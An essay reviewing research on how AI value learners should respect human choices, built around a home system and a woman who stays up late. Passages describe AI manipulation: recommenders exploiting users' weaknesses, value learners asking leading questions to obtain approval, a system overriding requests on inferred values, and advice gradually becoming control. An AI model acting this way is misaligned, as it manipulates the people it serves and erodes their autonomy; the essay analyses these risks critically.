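Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include everyone's power in the AI's goal and give extra weight to those who have little. They also object that mutual information has no clear connection to whether people can achieve their goals, so they define a person's power as

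I = log₂ Σ C(goal)², summed over the goals the person might have

C(goal) is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would achieve the goal if they adopted it. Someone who could achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring C favours reliability, so two goals the person is certain to achieve count for more than two that each have a 50% chance.

If we count only the goals of a late night and an early one, and ignore the discount, this measure distinguishes three ways of treating the woman:

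| Her situation | C(late night) | C(early night) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present judgement (β = 1) | 73% | 73% | 0.10 bits |
| Better judgement (β = 5) | 99% | 99% | 0.98 bits |
| The system always plays another episode | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The measure ranks improving her judgement first and full correction last, and it would also penalise a system that did the opposite of what she asked. But an AI that maximised her power by this measure would have a strong reason to improve her judgement if it could, whether or not she wanted that.

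Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI knows how she would behave with each goal she might have, but not that it knows what she wants. That is knowledge of her planner, and her behaviour can't establish either her planner or her reward function. On the temptation reading, for example, she would often fail to get an early night when she was trying for one, so the figures in the first row would be different. The 2026 paper is theoretical, and the researchers leave experiments to a companion paper. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham said only that such a goal might be safer for an AI than maximising utility directly.

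### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a different approach, in which an AI follows norms that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, instead of treating a person's preferences as its target. They accept that a reward function can be adequate for a narrow task like buying groceries, where a person usually knows how to trade price against quality. But an assistant that helps the same person for years will find that their preferences conflict between situations and change over time.

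When people drift, decide to become different, or adapt to bad circumstances, neither their old preferences nor their new ones are better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI needs a different standard, and that people already have one in their ideas about what makes a good assistant.

They add that developers already train language models in roughly this way, despite describing it as learning human preferences. Annotators usually judge whether each response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would like for themselves. Their answers are evidence about a standard for assistants, so the reward model isn't recovering any person's own reward function.

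A good assistant, on this account, doesn't presume to know what a person wants or assume that a preference in one situation applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets people's values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and might refuse to help.

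A home system that followed these norms would play another episode when the woman asked for one. If she had mentioned an early meeting, it might remind her of it once. It wouldn't lock the television or tell her that she really wanted to go to bed.

These norms don't remove the need to work out what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. If the system concluded that she valued her health and was giving in to temptation, it could cite this principle to justify refusing her another episode. That conclusion would rest on the same uncertain inference that any value learner makes. But the other norms would limit what the system did next, so a mistake would probably lead to an unwelcome reminder instead of an operation.

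The approach also depends on people agreeing about the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have the definitive list and think society should negotiate it. People may agree more easily on how an assistant should behave than on how to live, since those who disagree about late nights might all agree that the system shouldn't lie to her. They would be less likely to agree on how often it should offer advice she hasn't asked for.

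### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI includes norms of this kind in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, states that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which involves not steering them with an agenda. When instructions conflict, a *chain of command* gives priority to OpenAI, then to the developer who built the product, then to the user. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets.

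OpenAI (2025, version of October 27) acknowledges that empowering the user and preventing harm can conflict directly, such as when a user asks for self-harm instructions. It says a model should follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that require it to refuse or give a "safe completion". OpenAI also suggests that models can limit the damage from their errors by giving users the information they need to make informed decisions.

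OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. The company says "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions the models considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. This argument would apply even to users who made many mistakes about what is best for them, because it concerns who should have the authority to correct those mistakes.

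However, if the woman's home system ran on one of OpenAI's models, the chain of command would rank the manufacturer's instructions above hers. A manufacturer that earned more when people watched more could have some influence over how she spent her evenings, within OpenAI's limits.

Age also makes a difference. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. OpenAI openly made a normative assumption about whose choices need more protection, instead of leaving a model to infer it from each user's behaviour. Another update, on August 18, 2026, clarified the principles on relationships with teenagers and the handling of false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which list no change to the rules on adults' autonomy.

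### When the AI presents the options

All these ways of respecting choices face the difficulty that choices depend on how someone presents the options, and an AI often does the presenting. The home system could offer the next episode in several ways. Suppose the woman responds like this:

| How the system offers the next episode | Late nights in 100 | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Starts it unless she stops it | 90 | 0.47 bits |
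| Asks whether she wants it | 73 | 0.84 bits |
| Asks, and shows when she has to get up | 50 | 1 bit |

Her policy includes all three rows, so the system can't choose between them just by respecting it. If the system treats her choices as correct, all three are equally good. If it imitates her, it will reproduce whichever presentation it learned from. All three leave her way of deciding unchanged and both options available, so the opportunity criterion doesn't distinguish them either.

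Effective empowerment favours the reminder about getting up over the other presentations because it makes her orders hardest to predict, not because it informs her. If the reminder had persuaded her to go to bed early on 95 evenings in 100, effective empowerment would have counted against it. The norms of a good assistant give a more sensible reason to show her the time, which is that she might want to know it, but they don't settle how large the clock should be.

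The effect of presentation can also grow over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only give advice gains real control as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the AI's answers affect how quickly this happens. Developers may check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do will change during use. If the woman came to accept every suggestion, the system would decide how she spends her evenings, even if it never disobeyed an order.

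The difficulty arises only with choices that presentation can change. If she went to bed early before every important meeting, no matter how the system presented the options, her choice on those evenings would be a good guide to what she wants. For other choices, she could pick the presentation herself, perhaps by turning off automatic playback. Her choice of settings might depend on how the system presented the menu, but she would make it once, at a time she chose, instead of late every evening. Designers would still have to choose the initial settings, a problem that also arises with the missing default in definitions of override.

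### Using biases without correcting them

An AI that doesn't count any choice as an error can still learn which choices are easy to influence. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender system that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 candidates. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, such as its genre and characters, and five to what hooks the user, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches the whole video is

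P = exp(−D_R² − D_p²)

where D_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and D_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. A close match on either makes the user more likely to watch. But only preferences affect what watching is worth to the user, which is 10 − 100 × D_R². Doing something else instead is worth 0.

Suppose the system can choose between two videos:

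| | D_R² | D_p² | Chance of watching | Value to the user if watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video the user would enjoy | 0.05 | 0.6 | 52% | 5 |
| Video with effective tricks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 74% | −10 |

A system designed to maximise viewing will pick the second video. Gorman and Armstrong compared several systems, averaging the results over 150 simulated users. One system used information about both the users' preferences and their weaknesses to maximise viewing. It got users to watch about 77% of the time, and their average reward was about −2.4. An aligned system that always picked the video the user would most enjoy got them to watch only about 46% of the time, but their average reward was about +3.

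They also tested systems that were designed to maximise viewing but started with less information. One that had information only about the user's preferences did the least harm, because it began by offering videos the user would like. One that had information only about the user's weaknesses began by exploiting them. As both systems learned from what the user watched, they gradually behaved more like the system that had full information.

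Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for AIs at every level of power and alignment. This conflicts with trying to infer people's preferences by first modeling their biases, since an AI could use the same model to exploit those people.

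The simulation supports this advice mainly for the period before a system has learned much. In the long run, the outcome depended on the system's aim. The aligned system was also omniscient, but users were better off with it because it didn't use its knowledge to keep them watching. The size of the harm also depends on numbers Gorman and Armstrong chose. If a perfectly matched video were worth 15 to the user instead of 10, the average reward from the system that maximised viewing would be positive, even though it would recommend the same videos.

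In a field experiment with a recommender system, researchers found that people sometimes clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. An algorithm that counted those clicks as a sign of satisfaction would learn to make the search harder.

A home system could treat the woman in a similar way. If it knew that she gives little weight to tomorrow at eleven at night, it could save the best cliffhangers for then. It would never disobey her, remove an option or change how she decides, and it would rely on her deciding exactly as she does now. Anyone who objects has to say either that she doesn't want at least some of the late nights that result, or that an assistant shouldn't use her weaknesses against her regardless of what she wants. The second objection can rest on the norms of a good assistant, but an AI that followed those norms would still need some idea of what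 her weaknesses are.

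## Corrections a person asks for

The home system could learn about the woman's weaknesses by listening to her. Suppose she tells it at noon that she keeps putting off going to bed and wishes she didn't. If it helps her stop, it is correcting something she herself considers a mistake. That seems much easier to defend than correcting her without consent, based on a theory about what she wants.

### Preferences about preferences

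A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences or ways of deciding. The woman's desire for another episode is an ordinary preference, and her wish that she didn't keep putting off bedtime is a meta-preference. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Sotala argues that a standard utility function has difficulty representing this kind of conflict because it treats each preference as having no internal structure.

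Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI should model such wishes explicitly. The AI would start from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, then correct them using two kinds of meta-preference. *Unendorsed factors* are influences the person would rather not have on their decisions, such as prejudice or worry. *Decision desiderata* are properties the person wants their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. For the woman, the pull of a cliffhanger at eleven at night might be an unendorsed factor, and sticking to her noon plan might be a desideratum.

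In this model, something counts as a bias only if the person endorses, at some level, calling it one. This *endorsement criterion* favours the temptation reading of the woman's evenings, because she has said that the late nights are the mistakes. But her complaint, like a refusal, has more than one possible explanation. She may enjoy her late nights and complain about them because she thinks a sensible adult should. The criterion must therefore assume that people are usually right about which of their habits are errors. This normative assumption is more modest than the one ideal-advisor theories make, since it relies on the views of the actual person.

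The criterion also misses some errors. *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that people can be prejudiced without wanting to be, and often without realising it. Such a person may object to prejudice in general but never ask for help with their own.

### Four kinds of help

The home system could respond to the woman's complaint by giving her information, reminding her, holding her to a commitment or training her to decide differently. These kinds of help change her to different degrees.

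Information changes only what she believes. On the temptation reading, she already knows how tired she will be, so telling her again does nothing. But her 73 late nights are also consistent with her giving tomorrow its full weight but wrongly expecting only 1 unit of tiredness instead of 3. In that case, an accurate record of how tired she is in the mornings would be enough to change what she does in the evenings.

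For the other kinds of help, suppose that a reminder makes her give tomorrow two-thirds weight for that evening, and that successful training makes her give it full weight from then on. With a commitment, she chooses at noon, when she gives tonight and tomorrow equal weight, whether to lock the television for the coming night. If β = 1, she locks it on 73 days in 100.

| Help | What it changes | Late nights in 100 |
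|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 73 |
| Information, if she already knew the facts | Nothing | 73 |
| Information, if she had underestimated the tiredness | Her beliefs | 27 |
| Reminder | What she thinks about that evening | 50 |
| Lock that she sets at noon | What she can do at eleven | 20 |
| Training | How she weighs tomorrow | 27 |

If she stays up because of temptation, each late night leaves her 1 unit worse off, so the last column also shows her regret. The lock results in the least regret without changing how she decides.

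Information needs the least consent, because the person remains free to ignore it. The system should still respect her wish not to know something, since she can't unlearn it. A single request is enough for reminders, provided that she can turn them off completely and at once.

A binding commitment needs her explicit agreement beforehand, including on how long it lasts. She will often want to withdraw at eleven. Letting her cancel the lock immediately would put her back to 73 late nights, but she gives up too much if she can never cancel it. A lock that expires every morning, with an exception for emergencies, would let her change her mind with a delay of less than a day.

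Training needs the most consent, because it affects more than the habit she complained about. If she learns to fully weigh tomorrow's consequences, she may also do so when a friend wants to talk late into the night. She would need to know about such effects beforehand. She can stop the lessons whenever she likes, but stopping doesn't remove what she has learned, and she would be deciding whether to stop after the lessons had already changed her.

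The chance to withdraw matters because her request may be mistaken. If the slip reading is right after all, she loses 1 unit for each late night she gives up. She would lose about 16 units by trying the lock for 30 days, and could then abandon it. With training that brought her down to 27 late nights in 100, she would lose about 6,700 units over 40 years if the effect lasted. An AI that is unsure whether someone's request reflects what they really want should therefore start with help that is easy to undo.

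### How an AI can obtain a yes

A person's meta-preferences can conflict. *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives the example of someone who wants to avoid procrastination, but not if doing so would harm their imagination too much. The post assumes that higher-level preferences override lower ones, so a third-level preference for imagination could override part of the second-level wish to stop procrastinating. According to the post, this is a simplification, and nobody knows how to weigh the levels against each other.

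People may also endorse a rule and then reject what it implies. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress says there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Many people would like to avoid deciding this way, because an option they don't choose shouldn't affect their choice between the others. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy is also letting an unchosen option affect the choice, and most people would call that good manners. An AI that asked people only about the general rule might try to correct this kind of politeness too.

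The greater danger is that the AI could influence the person's answers by choosing the questions. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes this problem with its own suggestion that an AI could work with the meta-preferences a person would have endorsed if asked. For example, the home system could ask the woman whether she would like to stop wasting her evenings, or it could ask whether she would like it to take away the evenings she most enjoys.

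Suppose she is reluctant and would say yes to any given wording only 30% of the time. If her answers are independent, a system that tries ten wordings has a 97% chance of getting at least one yes. A stricter rule could require a yes to each of three different wordings. She would meet it only 3% of the time, while someone who said yes to any given wording 90% of the time would meet it 73% of the time. But the stricter rule works only if someone other than the AI chooses the wordings.

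An AI that aims to satisfy whatever preferences people agree to has an incentive to ask leading questions, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argues that value learners based on inverse reinforcement learning have the same incentive. He adds that teaching the AI concepts such as bias does not remove this incentive, because the AI could also manipulate what it counts as a bias.

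In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and a reader called jessicata replied that this doesn't happen in the usual kind of value learner. Such an AI assumes that a person's values were fixed before it acted, and treats their answers as evidence about those values. For example, suppose the home system thinks there is a 40% chance that the woman wants correction. A neutral question gets a truthful answer 80% of the time, while a leading question gets a yes 95% of the time whatever she wants.

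| Question | Chance of a yes | Chance that she wants correction, after a yes | The same, after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 73% | 14% |
| Leading | 95% | 40% | 40% |

The system learns nothing from a yes to the leading question. The neutral question may make it more or less confident, but on average its estimate will still be 40%. It therefore can't expect to raise its estimate by choosing one question over the other. Christiano added that an AI that didn't notice its wording influenced the answer wouldn't choose the wording for that purpose.

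If the designers instead define wanting correction as saying yes when asked, the system gets a yes 95% of the time by asking the leading question. Armstrong describes a robot that can deliver something to a person's home or, using more energy, to their office. If the designers define the person's preference as the answer they give when asked, the robot will make them say "home" if it can.

Christiano thought that nobody would naturally build a value learner this way. Armstrong replied that most value-learning proposals let the AI's actions affect the values it learns, and that he was fairly sure methods based on human approval do too. Christiano seems right about a Bayesian learner with a sensible model of people's answers, but he agreed that building such a model is very difficult. A system trained to obtain approval lacks this protection because it is rewarded for a yes whether or not the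 yes is informative.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests another safeguard, which is to infer what a person wants from data the AI can't influence, such as their behaviour over the past year. The home system would then try to establish what the woman's reward function was that year, instead of what it is now. It couldn't change the evidence unless it was already running her lights and television then. It would also take longer to respond if she really changed her mind. And if she had never mentioned her bedtime that year, the system would have to guess what she would have said, which again depends on the question it imagines asking her.

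### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists and lawyers have argued about a similar criterion for *nudges*, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Robert Sugden, who had already criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, questioned whether people want this help. Sunstein defended the criterion in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) by distinguishing three groups of cases.

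Some nudges help people reach a clear goal they already have. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders. Meredith wants to lose weight and is glad when restaurants start showing calories. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. When the university starts enrolling everyone automatically, with the option to leave, she is pleased to stay in. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which finds a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

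Other people know they have a problem with self-control. Ted, for example, wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. The woman's complaint about her bedtime would put her in this group too.

In the remaining cases, the nudge creates the approval. Mary is equally happy whether her employer enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan or an expensive, comprehensive one. Thomas is unsure about an operation and follows his doctor's advice. He has the operation if the doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is content either way. Jonathan liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it.

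Sunstein accepts that the criterion doesn't tell the doctor what to advise. He thinks someone must then investigate directly what is good for people, or find out what well-informed people actively choose. He still sees some use for the criterion, because it rules out nudges whose results people dislike. But he admits that this may not be entirely comforting if the nudge has changed what people like, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

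In his reply, *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (2017), Sugden agrees that the criterion works for people like Luke and Meredith. He disagrees about Thomas, because Thomas's judgement depends on the context and so can't determine which context he should decide in. Even if Thomas is content with his choice, he might read a medical website that emphasises the risks shortly before the operation and wish he had refused. Sugden concludes that the criterion needs some way to choose between the judgements a person makes in different contexts, and that this brings back the assumption of hidden, consistent preferences, which he doubts people have.

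As with Bob and his conspiracy theories, an AI can't conclude that a change was right because the person approves of it afterwards. Asking for the woman's consent first helps only if her answer doesn't depend on how the system asks. If she gives the same answer at noon, at eleven and the next morning, and to a friend as well as to the system, Sugden's objection is much weaker.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did, although only 15% agreed strongly. Sugden replied that the question was very easy to agree with, since it covered every part of life and any issue, "large or small". It also began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge.

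Sugden proposed looking at how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. Some gambling websites have a "panic button" that locks users out of their accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report he cites, users of a British firm with 2.7 million online customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly 0.1% of customers a week, and at most about 6% a year, which assumes nobody used the button twice.

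These figures measure different things. Many of the firm's customers may gamble without any problem, and some who do have a problem won't foresee it, like the naive diner who walks past the doughnut shop, so the figure for the button probably understates how many gamblers need help. The survey probably overstates how many people want to be restricted, because someone can admit to a weakness and want only a reminder. Neither figure measures how many people would accept an AI that changed how they decide.

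Sunstein also cites surveys in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, in which strong majorities support nudges towards healthy living. Sugden accepts this evidence of political support but suspects that some people want the nudges for others and tolerate being nudged themselves as a minor inconvenience.

Binding commitments are awkward for Sugden's opportunity criterion, under which more options are better for a person. The economist Christian Schubert objected that people may want to develop themselves by restricting their future opportunities. Sugden replied in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that his view is compatible with self-development and that preferences for such restrictions are less common than Schubert suggests. Even if such preferences are rare, the woman has stated one. A television she can lock at noon gives her an extra option, but only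 by removing another at eleven.

### Software that teaches people to plan

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tested an automated tutor that trains people to decide differently. They used a game in which players move a spider through a web and win or lose money at each of three steps. The amounts are hidden, but a player can pay $1 to reveal any one of them. The amount is at most $4 at the first step and up to $48 at the last. The best strategy is to look at the possible final destinations first and stop looking as soon as one is worth $48.

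Because players have to click to reveal an amount, the software can track how they plan as well as where they go. The tutor calculates how much worse each click is than the best available one, which applies regret to steps of thinking instead of actions. After a poor click, the tutor shows the player what they should have looked at and makes them wait, longer for worse errors. A player who moves without any planning has to wait 42 seconds.

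In the first experiment, 151 people played ten training rounds with feedback on their planning, feedback on their moves only, or no feedback, then played 20 rounds without help. Later experiments tested other people on a longer flight-planning game, either immediately or a day after training, and on a more realistic task, searching for cheap hotels for a road trip. In the scores below, 0 means choosing a route at random and 100 means planning optimally or close to it.

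| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game, immediately | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The training clearly worked in similar games, and its effect lasted at least a day. The benefit was much smaller in the road-trip task, where the tutor's advantage over feedback on moves could easily be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside an experiment, because their participants could guess that the two tasks were related. A tutor for everyday decisions would probably have to teach people as they make those decisions.

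Another of their experiments tested the tutor's explanations and delays separately and together. When the tutor explained the better choice without imposing a delay, people did no better than with no feedback. The delay alone didn't help significantly either. With both, the average score rose from 75.8 to 87.5. The tutor therefore did more than give people information they were free to ignore, and anyone agreeing to such training should know that it uses penalties.

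In a follow-up, people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage but did no particular harm. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before releasing such tutors. It is also a problem for consent, because a person who agrees to learn a strategy for one purpose may also use it in situations where they never agreed to change their behavior.

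All the participants gave informed consent in advance, but to a study whose scoring rules the researchers had set, so nobody had to infer what the participants wanted. The woman's evenings have no such scoring rules. The researchers also describe an application closer to her request, an app that would give people negative feedback when they drift from a task they have chosen and positive feedback when they return to it. The user sets the goal, and the software corrects only departures from it.

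### Training people to suit the learning system

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people give feedback to a learning system. Such systems assume a rule that connects people's reward functions to their answers. The team tried to make people follow this rule, whereas researchers usually try to make the rule more realistic.

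In their game, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compare two short stretches of driving. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, scoring −1. The other makes three moves towards it, scoring −3, but ends up six moves closer than the first. Someone who adds up the points so far prefers the first stretch, but someone who judges by regret prefers the second, because the first vehicle will lose 6 more points than the second on the way to the destination.

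The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then trained some people to add up points and others to judge by regret, with practice and feedback. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made people's answers fit the intended rule significantly better than an untrained group's. Training in adding up points also carried over to a different game with other rewards, but training in judging by regret did not, perhaps because it was tiring.

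Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Some people were asked "Which path do you prefer?", others which path had better immediate outcomes, and others which path reflected better decision-making. With nine people per group, only the question about immediate outcomes significantly shifted answers towards its intended rule. In a later version with random events, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly shifted answers towards another. The groups were small, but the results support Armstrong's concern that whoever words a question can affect the answer, even by accident.

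If such training works, it offers a way around the impossibility theorem. The designers know the planner behind a person's answers because they taught the person to use it, so they can infer the reward function from the answers. But this assumes that people apply the rule to what they really want, which is easier in an experiment where researchers tell them what every coin is worth.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they don't try to change people's reward functions, only how people use them to answer. The training wasn't mainly correcting errors, since untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the sum of points. Teaching people to add up points moved them away from their usual way of judging, to match the simpler rule that an algorithm might assume. That is harmless in a game if people know the training's purpose. It would be much less innocent if a home system taught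 the woman to make choices it could predict more easily and told her that it was helping her decide.

### Handing over the decision

People can also let an AI decide without asking it to correct them. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, a small case study of trainee mathematics teachers, describes one trainee who asked an AI for a complete lesson plan, then copied and formatted it, though she later said she had not been very sure it was a good design. Another trainee began with his own framework but later adopted an activity from the AI without any visible reason for thinking it suitable.

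The study suggests that giving trainees a finished plan changes their job from building a lesson to authorising one. It compares this to *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely on automated recommendations instead of judging the evidence themselves, but it did not measure that bias. With so few trainees, it can't show how common the behaviour is. It does show why accepting an AI's suggestion is weak evidence of endorsing it. The first trainee accepted the plan despite her doubts, and a system that recorded only her acceptance would have counted it as approval.

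She could easily withdraw her consent. Once she noticed a specific gap in the plan, she began to rebuild it. But she had to know enough about teaching to notice the gap, and a trainee who always starts from finished plans gets less practice at finding gaps.
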